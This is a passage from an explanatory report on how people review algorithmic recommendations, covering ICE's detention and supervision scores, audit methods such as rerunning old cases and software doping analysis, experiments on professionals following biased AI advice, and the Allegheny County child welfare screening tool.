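A larger dispute could now make the settlement moot in many cases. The second Trump administration argues that it can detain unauthorised immigrants without bond until their cases end, even if they already live in the country. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against this policy. The Supreme Court has agreed to review it, according to Law360's *Justices To Review Trump's No-Bond Migrant Detention Policy*. If the government wins, many of these cases will no longer involve a release decision for a tool to advise on or an official to review.

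### The Hurricane Score

ICE has used a different model, the Hurricane Score, for people it supervises outside detention. The model is trained on past cases and rates each person's likelihood of absconding from 1 to 5. Officers use the rating to decide how closely to monitor the person, for instance with an ankle monitor or a phone app. As with the older tool, ICE describes the score as advice and leaves the decision to the officer.

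Critics object that the model's inputs include data from earlier monitoring, such as recorded violations and time in the programme. Suppose two men each come home late once a month. One wears an ankle monitor, which records every late return, while the other only reports by phone and has a clean record. The first man's score rises, which gives his officer a reason to keep the ankle monitor on. This would be a feedback loop much like the one in predictive policing.

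The objection has limits, because missing a court date or an appointment is a sensible predictor of absconding, and ICE can record it for everyone in the same way. The developers could reduce the problem by counting only violations that every form of monitoring would detect, but an officer reviewing a single file cannot tell whether they have done so.

### Version histories and old cases

Journalists did not report the June 2017 change until a year later, and researchers got the official data to measure it even later. Evans and Koulish had been trying to obtain the tool's rules since 2014, when the department at first replied that it had no relevant documents. They reached a settlement the day before President Trump took office in 2017, but the version history they obtained ended in October 2016, eight months before the change.

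A public version history would have exposed the change on the first day. It would need to list every possible output, score and threshold, with the date and reason for each change. A vague summary would not be enough. In 2014, ICE told its own offices that it was strengthening "alignment", a term that does not reveal that a drug conviction now counted double. Even if the newer American rules on high-impact AI cover the tool, the tests and human oversight they require would not replace publishing what changed.

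Rerunning old cases through the new version would show how much the update changed the tool's recommendations. Before the June update, New York had 874 cases with two low ratings, and the old version recommended release in 599 of them. The new version would have recommended release in none. An analyst could have made this comparison in an afternoon, before ICE used the update.

The same method could answer the question Hausman had to leave open. An analyst would run the old cases four times: with the old scores and recommendation rules, with only the scores changed, with only the rules changed, and with both changed. If changing only the scores moved 200 people from release to detention, and changing only the rules moved 599, ICE would know how much each part contributed. If ICE added nationality from its own files, it could also see whether the update affected some nationalities more than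 others.

A rerun compares a new version of the program with an old one, so it cannot find a skew that was there from the start, such as the 7 points for a drunk driving charge. It also requires the agency to keep the old inputs and a working copy of the old program.

### Software doping analysis

Another approach, called software doping analysis, looks for unjustified differences within a single version of a program. It was developed by the computer scientists Sebastian Biewer, Holger Hermanns and colleagues. Software is "doped" if it contains hidden behaviour that serves its maker and not its users or the public. The standard example is the diesel car whose software cleaned the exhaust properly only when it detected an official emissions test.

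The idea is that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. Someone first chooses a set of standard inputs, a way to measure the distance between two inputs, a way to measure the distance between two outputs, and a limit on how far the outputs may differ. A program P passes if, for every standard input x and every other input y,

output distance between P(x) and P(y) ≤ f(input distance between x and y)

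The function f sets the limit. It usually allows larger differences in output when the inputs differ more.

The 2015 version of ICE's tool fails a test of this kind. Suppose two men are alike except that one crossed the border on 20 December 2013 and the other on 10 January 2014, 21 days later. If their flight scores may differ by 1 point plus a tenth of a point per day, the limit is 3.1 points. With the family ties from the earlier example, the men score −3 and 11, a difference of 14 points.

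The method could help a reviewer who sees only one file. A program would search for an imaginary case similar to hers but with a very different result, and show her both. In the hypothetical rent office, a caseworker with a claimant who scored 75 might learn that an otherwise identical claimant born in the country would score 60. That would reveal the deputy mayor's fifteen points, but she would still have to decide whether the difference was justified.

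However, software doping analysis would not have caught the most important change. The analysis checks whether a program treats similar people similarly, and after June 2017 the tool did, because it recommended release for no one. To detect the change, an analyst would have to rerun old cases through the new version and compare its recommendations with the old version's.

The result also depends on who chooses the distances. A formula that uses distance from the parental home as a proxy can pass if the agency decides that a student who lives near their parents is very different from one who doesn't, but it fails if the agency decides that this difference should not count. The search may also miss a violation, because nobody can try every possible input, and a dishonest developer can build a model that looks fair under inspection. The analyst must also be able to run the program, so ICE would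 have had to hand over software whose rules it had kept secret for years.

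## An experiment on whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI

ICE's records show what officials decided after seeing a recommendation, but people can still disagree about why. An experiment can give better evidence about the reasons, because researchers control the advice and can compare people who receive it with people who decide alone.

A reviewer might accept a biased recommendation for several reasons, each of which should lead to different behaviour. If she defers to the machine (automation bias), her decisions should move towards its advice whichever group it favours. If she uses the machine to support her own preferences (selective adherence), its advice should change her decisions mainly when it favours people she already prefers. If she cannot see the bias, she should rely on the system less once she learns of it.

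In summer 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

### The hiring and lending tasks

The researchers first recruited 528 people from the general population of both countries to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. Each also decided how much of a loan to repay. A banker would lend them 100 points, the loan would grow to 300, and they could return any amount from 0 to 300. On average they returned 108.

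The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. Human resources staff hired one applicant for the adding task, paid a wage of 100 points and earned 4 points for each correct sum. Bankers lent 100 points and received whatever the applicant had decided to repay. A hundred points were worth €4.30, so the choices had real but very small consequences for both sides.

The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education and income, along with an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Before choosing, they stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Then 460 of them decided without advice, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 from a discriminatory one.

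### The two systems

The researchers trained both systems on the 528 applicants using random forests, which combine many decision trees. The discriminatory system used all six characteristics. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair system left out gender and nationality.

The researchers first tried to make the fair system by reweighting the training data, but they couldn't protect both characteristics satisfactorily at the same time, so they removed the characteristics instead. This lowered the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. Other data could still act as proxies for the removed characteristics, and experts at a later workshop doubted that removing characteristics is enough to make a system fair.

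Both systems showed users an overall grade for each applicant, on a five-step scale from "−−" to "++", and a grade for each characteristic, so a user of the discriminatory system could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would prevent this. Questions about the instructions screened out 985 people who had misunderstood the task, so those who remained probably knew which kind of system they had.

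### How the researchers measured bias

No single choice could show whether a professional preferred men, because the man might also have had the better interview. The researchers therefore analysed thousands of choices together, using an equation of this form:

choice = a + b × woman + c × Italian + d × education + e × age + f × income + g × interview + error

Here "choice" is 1 if the professional picked the first applicant and 0 otherwise. "Woman" is 1 if the first applicant was a woman and the second a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they had the same gender. "Italian" works the same way, and the remaining terms are differences between the two applicants. So b is the advantage of being a woman when everything else on the screen is equal.

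Without AI, b was about 0.04, so a woman would win roughly 54 of 100 such contests against a man. The effect of a candidate's nationality depended on the professional's own nationality. A version of the equation that allows for this implies that German professionals would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44 times in 100, and Italian professionals about 51 times.

### Did people follow the advice?

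The Centre's descriptions of this result seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they followed the advice in 55% of cases.

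The figures support the claim that professionals "largely ignored" the advice. When one applicant led by two grades, the widest gap the experiment allowed, professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People who followed the advice in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the other nine would produce the same result, because 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%. The professionals followed both systems equally often, which means only that both had an equally weak effect.

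Ignoring the AI's advice cost the professionals money. Human resources staff with the discriminatory system hired people who averaged 59.9 correct sums, while the applicants it recommended averaged 64.8. The difference was worth about 84 cents. Staff without AI hired people who averaged 59.1, no better than picking at random. Bankers with the discriminatory system got back 109.8 points per loan and could have got 119.8 by following its advice. The researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, so these figures may make the software look better than it is.

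The discriminatory system also gave more profitable advice than the fair one. In hiring, the applicants recommended by the fair system averaged 61.2 sums, 3.6 fewer than those recommended by the discriminatory system. A professional who knowingly followed the discriminatory system might therefore have done so for the money, without wishing to favour men.

### What happened to women and Italians

Weak advice could still change outcomes, because the professionals' own leanings were weak too. For example, a shift of five percentage points against women would reduce their wins from 54 in 100 to 49.

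With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory system, choices moved against women, but the Centre's publications differ on how far. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the 2025 report says that the preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. If the 2025 report is right, the discriminatory system brought the overall gender result closer to equality because it happened to push against an existing bias.

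The result for nationality is clearer. The discriminatory system made professionals less likely to choose Italians, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system did little to help Italians, because German professionals remained biased against them. It is unclear why the fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. It labelled both gender and nationality irrelevant, so both biases should have shrunk if a reminder were enough.

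### Did the system serve people's own preferences?

The Centre concludes that professionals followed the discriminatory system more when it matched their own preferences. This is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it may seem. Suppose that, without advice, one manager would choose the woman in 60 of 100 pairs and another in 45, and that a system favouring men lowers both figures by five. The first manager then agrees with the system in 45 pairs and the second in 60, although the advice influenced them equally. Selective adherence would require a bigger shift in the manager who already preferred men.

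Gaudeul and colleagues found in this comparison that professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as without one. This suggests that the person's bias and the machine's are separate and add together. The comparisons between groups of professionals are more mixed. The system's preference for men influenced male professionals more than female ones, which fits selective adherence. The report gives contradictory results for nationality, with the system influencing Italians more in one passage and Germans more in another.

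The same comparison tested a worry about fair systems. The economist T. A. Khan has argued that accurate, unbiased advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a manager will hire the woman only if her work would be better by at least 2 points. With exact advice, the manager sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If accurate advice had had this effect in the experiment, preferences would have mattered more with the fair system than without AI, but they did not.

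Participants in this experiment could probably see the bias, since the researchers told them about it and displayed it on the screen. Yet users of the two systems rated them as about equally fair. On a four-point scale, the fair system scored only 0.03 points higher among bankers and 0.14 higher among human resources staff, and neither difference was statistically significant. People may know that a system treats men and women differently without regarding that as unfair.

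### What the professionals said

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with seven of them. These conversations are better evidence of how professionals reason than of how common each view is.

Many participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. A German finance employee asked whose perspective the decision should reflect, and said: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Research by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, which Gaudeul and colleagues cite, may help explain this. It suggests that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, because responsibility seems to shift to whoever told them to use it.

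A reviewer who believes that her organisation wants a skewed result has little reason to correct it. This is a fourth explanation, separate from trust in the machine, personal prejudice and ignorance of the bias. It would also fit the behaviour of ICE officers, who rarely departed from recommendations to detain.

The volunteers thought they were better than software at judging an individual case, particularly at reading an interview or seeing how several facts fit together. Their confidence may have been misplaced, because the model was a random forest, which can take combinations of characteristics into account. The display graded each characteristic separately, so the model looked as if it simply added up points. The volunteers also asked to learn how their decisions had turned out, because without feedback they could not tell when to trust the system.

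A workshop with 14 experts in AI, design and ethics proposed that people and systems check each other. The Centre then recommended that organisations record the reasons for overrides and review them for bias. Such a review would suit a process like DUO's, where staff choices added more to the gap than the score did.

### A much stronger effect in an American experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice far more closely. They recruited 528 Americans online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five male candidates at a time. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to choose three for interview, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose both candidates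 from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI advice. They based the moderate bias on their measurements of how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking CVs, and also created a version with the preference reversed. For the severe bias, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the advice favoured the white candidates and how likely participants were to choose both of them.

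| AI advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: participants chose both white candidates | Low-status jobs: advice favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants chose both white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
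| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed the system whether it favoured white candidates or went against them, as deference to the machine predicts. Selective adherence predicts that people with stronger racial stereotypes would respond differently, but neither measured stereotypes nor stated beliefs helped explain the choices. A low opinion of the advice did little to reduce its influence. In high-status jobs, people who called the advice poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates when severely biased advice went against those candidates than when they had no advice.

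Participants' inability to see the bias could also explain much of this. Wilson and colleagues did not tell participants that the advice was biased or that the study concerned race, and participants could not have detected the bias from one screen. Two of the six ways to recommend two of four candidates pick both from the same group, so a system choosing at random would do this one time in three. Each participant saw only three screens with advice.

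The task also gave participants little reason to disagree with the advice. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the advice to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. The European professionals had just stated their own preferences, knew what the system would do, and saw applicants who differed in several ways. Any of these differences might explain why advice shifted one group's choices by about 40 percentage points and the other's by about five.

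### Experiments with officials and risk scores

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence separately in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, the 605 participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than an equivalent one from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but an official who defers equally to a biased machine and a biased colleague will still pass on the bias.

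In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern is called selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, which repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants.

The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more aware of discrimination. If so, awareness can reduce selective adherence. But the officials might also have known which answers were respectable and shown less bias in the survey than they would at work. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparable group from before the scandal.

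Police officers in another Dutch experiment did use advice selectively. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that officers followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This differs from following a stereotype, since an officer's intuition may be sound. But officers whose intuition is biased will be hard to correct with a fair system, though those with good intuition may resist a biased one.

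An older American experiment found a racial difference in how people used risk scores. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), asked online workers to predict defendants' risk with or without a score. Showing the score led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Participants also predicted less accurately than the score, even when they could see it, and were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. The experiment supports selective adherence, although the participants were not judges and no defendant's freedom depended on their predictions.

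### Warnings, training and explanations

Participants in the European experiment got a blunter warning than most software would give, yet they followed the system labelled discriminatory as often as the one labelled fair. However, no group used the discriminatory system without the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed it more often if they had not been warned.

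Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so asking people how much they rely on a system is not a good check. An agency that surveyed its caseworkers about automation bias could get sincere answers that bore little relation to their decisions.

Wilson and colleagues had half the participants take an implicit association test before screening CVs, an exercise close to the unconscious bias training that many employers use. The other half took the test afterwards. It measures how quickly someone pairs racial groups with words or pictures of high and low status. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job by up to 13%. For high-status jobs, this meant that participants selected more Black and Hispanic candidates.

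The effect is promising but uncertain, because no single comparison between the two orders was statistically significant. The exercise also seems to have changed whom people preferred without making them more resistant to the advice. A reviewer could therefore finish such training with fewer stereotypes and still follow a machine's biased advice. Knowing about stereotypes may still help people rely less on a biased system. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased system.

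Research that Wilson and colleagues review suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance, depending on their type, and are more valuable when the task is difficult. But the Dutch police experiment found that explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations.

In the European experiment, the explanations may themselves have passed on some of the bias. The grade for nationality shifted choices towards Germans even after the researchers accounted for the overall grade and the applicant's actual characteristics. The grade for gender had only a marginal effect. A reviewer who sees a minus beside "Italian" learns that the system uses nationality, which she needs to know to object, but she may also take the minus as information about the applicant. An agency could avoid this by showing the explanation to an auditor instead, or to the reviewer only after she has recorded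 her own view. The researchers tested neither arrangement.

### From experiments to public offices

When a caseworker stops a rent subsidy, the tenant may lose their home, while an applicant in the European experiment lost €4.30. Higher stakes could make reviewers more careful. Caseworkers can also read files and telephone people, whereas the professionals had six facts about a stranger. But caseworkers may also be influenced by their workloads, superiors and years of habit, and they would not usually see an honest label saying that their software discriminates. No public officials in these experiments received advice from a language model, which could generate fluent arguments for its recommendation.

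A field experiment on real decisions found that an algorithm influenced decision-makers much less than in the American hiring study. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, and chose at random which model's score to display. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

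These officers had essays, recommendation letters and their own training to rely on, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. Their behaviour is good evidence that experts with full files need not defer to a score, but weaker evidence that they would correct a biased one. Both models were trained on the university's past admissions decisions, so if those decisions had disadvantaged one group, both scores could have had the same bias, and switching between them would not have revealed it.

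Recruitment data offer more direct support for human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the lists from automatic matching alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. Unlike the laboratory tasks, this was ordinary work with real vacancies. But searching for candidates is a different job from reviewing a finished recommendation, because a recruiter who searches can find people the software would have left out.

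## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, where staff overrode the score

Green's survey found that officials mostly override algorithms badly, but Green treats the child welfare staff of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as an exception. Much of the evidence that human review can reduce bias in real decisions comes from the county.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. Its hotline records about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county can't investigate every call. An investigation burdens a family that has done nothing wrong, but wrongly dismissing a call can lead to a child's death.

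### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect, a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that screeners had long been able to consult the county's linked records on everyone in the household, but had little guidance on how to use them.

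In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. The inputs include earlier reports to child welfare, public benefits, court and jail records, and mental health services, but not race. The first version estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care and how likely someone was to report the child again. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the report.

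If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software marked the report for "mandatory" investigation. The screener could still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval. Later versions predict only whether the child will be removed from the home, and they show a high-risk notice instead of a number for most of the top scores. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

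The screener also knows what the caller said, for example that a toddler is alone in the flat at that moment. The score reflects only what county agencies have recorded about the family.

### Why poorer families have longer records

In 2022, the Pulitzer Center reported critics' objection that the county's data mostly concerned poor people. A mother who gets addiction treatment through a public programme, receives benefits and has spent a night in the county jail may have a record for each, while a mother with the same addiction who pays a private clinic may have none. The model then has more evidence of risk for the poorer mother, even if both mothers' children are equally safe.

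Use of public services can therefore be a proxy for poverty and, in Allegheny County, also for race. According to the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), 77% of the heads of household in its family shelters were Black in 2022–23, compared with 14% of the county's population.

Past reports also count towards the score, so families that neighbours and teachers often report can score higher. Research reviewed in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that agencies watch some families too closely and that tools such as Allegheny's take in the resulting data. A feedback loop would form if a high score led to an investigation and the record of that investigation raised the family's next score.

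The outcome the model predicts may also be skewed, because removing a child is partly the agency's own decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model trained on such decisions would treat some of that difference as a difference in risk.

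### A fault that produced wrong scores

For part of the tool's first years, database queries wrongly returned zero for some inputs, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether screeners would follow wrong scores. Deliberately giving screeners wrong scores for real families would have been unethical.

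Researchers recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. Most were equal or close. If screeners simply followed the displayed score, families with the same displayed score would be investigated equally often, whatever their correct score was.

Screeners often made up for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high, which they corrected noticeably only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all families with the "mandatory" label and 57% of those who had it by mistake.

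The results of the investigations suggest that these were good decisions. In the same 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The staff who decided whether to provide services had not seen the score.

Screeners did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, so the change was in which families they chose.

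One weakness is that some records change as a case develops. If an investigator finds that a different adult was responsible, the recalculated score may reflect that discovery, which would make the screener look more perceptive than she was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

Screeners could correct for the false zeros because they still had the original records and the information from the call. They do not seem to have discovered the fault itself. The tool showed them only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have exposed the error. Showing the inputs might also have led screeners to trust the display and stop checking the original records.

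### Staff decisions compared with the score alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined what would have happened if the score had decided every case in which staff had a choice. They reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points under the score alone, and was 9 points under the staff's actual decisions.

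The county then told the researchers that some of their data contained errors, including duplicate identity numbers for some children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with corrected data.

| | Original data: staff with the tool | Original data: score alone | Corrected data: staff with the tool | Corrected data: score alone |
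|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 61.8% | 71.0% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| White children investigated | 52.8% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 9.0 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Accuracy for all children | 46.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% | 48.4% |

Correcting the data barely changed the racial gap but reversed the accuracy result. In the original data, staff appeared to give up 4.5 points of accuracy for a smaller gap, but in the corrected data they were 2 points more accurate than the score. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about whether staff or the score is more accurate, so the evidence does not show that narrowing the gap reduced accuracy.

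The corrected comparison is also flawed, because relying on the score alone would have meant investigating many more children. The figures imply a rate of 59% for Black and white children together, compared with 47% for staff. Interpolating between the tool's "mandatory" and high-risk groups suggests that a cut-off strict enough to match the staff's overall rate would have narrowed the gap between Black and white children to about 15 points, which is still twice the staff's gap.

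A narrow gap doesn't prove good judgement either, since a lottery would produce no gap on average, and staff who ignored the score at random would also have narrowed it. The fault provides better evidence that staff used some judgement when they departed from the score, because the families they investigated despite low scores often turned out to need services.

### What screeners knew that the model did not

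In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one of the researchers describes sitting beside a screener. A relative had reported that a young couple left their one-year-old unsupervised in a filthy house and used cocaine. Medical and criminal records showed past drug problems. But a visit had found the house clean, the mother a year sober and at home full time, and the father employed. However, the father said he was using drugs again.

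A model that counts old records would be ill-suited to assessing this family, because the mother's recovery makes her past a poor guide to the present and the father's admission is a new reason for concern. A screener can weigh both and ask whether the relative saw the cocaine or only suspected it.

Screeners were also not trying to predict what the model predicts. Cheng's team found in interviews that staff disagreed with the outcomes chosen for the tool and with how its accuracy was measured. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging staff by the tool's predictions to scoring players on a game they are not playing. A child's high chance of entering foster care within two years does not determine whether today's call justifies a visit, especially if an investigator saw the family last month.

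This may explain how staff narrowed a racial gap that they could not have seen in any single file. If the score gave too much weight to long records, and Black families had longer records, a screener who relied more on the allegation would narrow the gap without trying to.

Recordings of caseworkers' discussions fit this account. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on history and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but they did not oppose such tools on principle. Their reasons were plausible, though people can use "context" to defend a decision they have already made.

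### Did the tool itself narrow the gap?

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the score to decide cases alone. They compare staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

Before the county adopted the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or 65%, among the highest-risk reports. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half, though that estimate is less certain.

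The method measures how much more the investigation rate changed for one group than for the other. It assumes nothing else changed the gap at the same time. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could partly check this against abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without a score. They had no such comparison for the decision to investigate. The overall gap widened again in later years, although the reduction among the highest-risk families lasted.

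The tool appears to have reduced bias in staff decisions more than staff corrected bias in the tool. The racial gap shrank most where the tool made it harder to close a report. Staff had apparently been closing reports on some high-risk white families without investigating, and more of these families were investigated once closing a report required a supervisor's approval. Before the tool was introduced, some screeners had much larger racial gaps than their colleagues, and the differences between screeners shrank afterwards.

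Cheng's result is compatible with this one, because the score alone would have produced the widest gap, staff alone a smaller one, and staff with the tool the smallest. The corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues show the same order, with gaps of 17.9 points for the score alone, 7.8 for staff before the tool and 7.1 for staff with it. But they suggest that the tool itself narrowed the gap only slightly. Stapleton and colleagues cover fewer years and count children, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports, which may explain part of the difference.

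Other evaluations also found modest effects. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations of Black children fell slightly and those of white children rose slightly. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) summarises an evaluation that found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes by race, and some gains in accuracy that partly faded.

Two of the three researchers behind the most favourable study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county and still work with it. They disclose this and use a standard method, but an independent replication would be welcome. In its own summary, the county credits the tool with reducing the gap among the highest-risk families by 83%, but the published figure of 65% is the better one to use.

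### A randomised trial in Colorado

A county in Colorado tested a similar tool in a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly selected the households whose scores social workers could see. Teams of about five people discussed each report, and they consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

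Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so this result is suggestive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, with stronger statistical support.

The teams did this without investigating more families overall or favouring those with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing among families with similar scores. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not have the score, and only 0.1 above when it did.

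The teams' notes suggest a possible reason. When the score was available, the teams wrote more about custody, siblings and recent changes. Because the model summarised the family's history, they may have had more time for the current allegation, which the model did not use. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

Grimon and Mills also estimated that following the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff decisions did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm more. Like Cheng's comparison, this estimate describes a policy that nobody tried, but here a randomised trial shows that staff with the score did better than staff without it.

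Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. With the score, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The evidence on Black children is thin, however, because they made up only about 4% of the sample, and some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 children.

### Use of the tool in 2026

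Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as a support for professional judgement and says the department has helped other places explore similar models. The county has changed the model and the rules for high and low scores several times since 2016, so results from the first version may not fully apply to the current one.

Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race. Allegheny's results don't show that those decisions were wrong, since a tool without the same records, staff or approval rules could have different effects.

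### Judges who overrode risk scores

Research on American judges is much less encouraging. Kentucky told judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and the economist Alex Albright found that racial gaps grew afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the study as showing that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely, which would have widened the statewide gap even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

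In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that judges consulted when sentencing people for non-violent crimes. The score influenced judges' decisions, but they often gave young defendants lighter sentences than it suggested. The tool rated young people as high risk because they reoffend more, while many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. The tool did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending, and racial gaps grew in the courts that appeared to use it most.

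Judges' leniency towards young people shows why accuracy is an incomplete test of an override. A judge who spares a 19-year-old from prison may agree that the risk is high and still think prison would be wrong. Researchers who count only reoffending will record that decision as a mistake.

Bail decisions are easier to judge this way, because the law asks mainly about the risk that a defendant will flee or commit a crime before trial. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking details.

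De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where judges also treated wrong recommendations unevenly. Human error had made some recommendations too harsh and others too lenient. Judges tended to discount the ones that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with those that were too lenient for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners did the reverse, mostly correcting scores that were too low.

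### When overrides help

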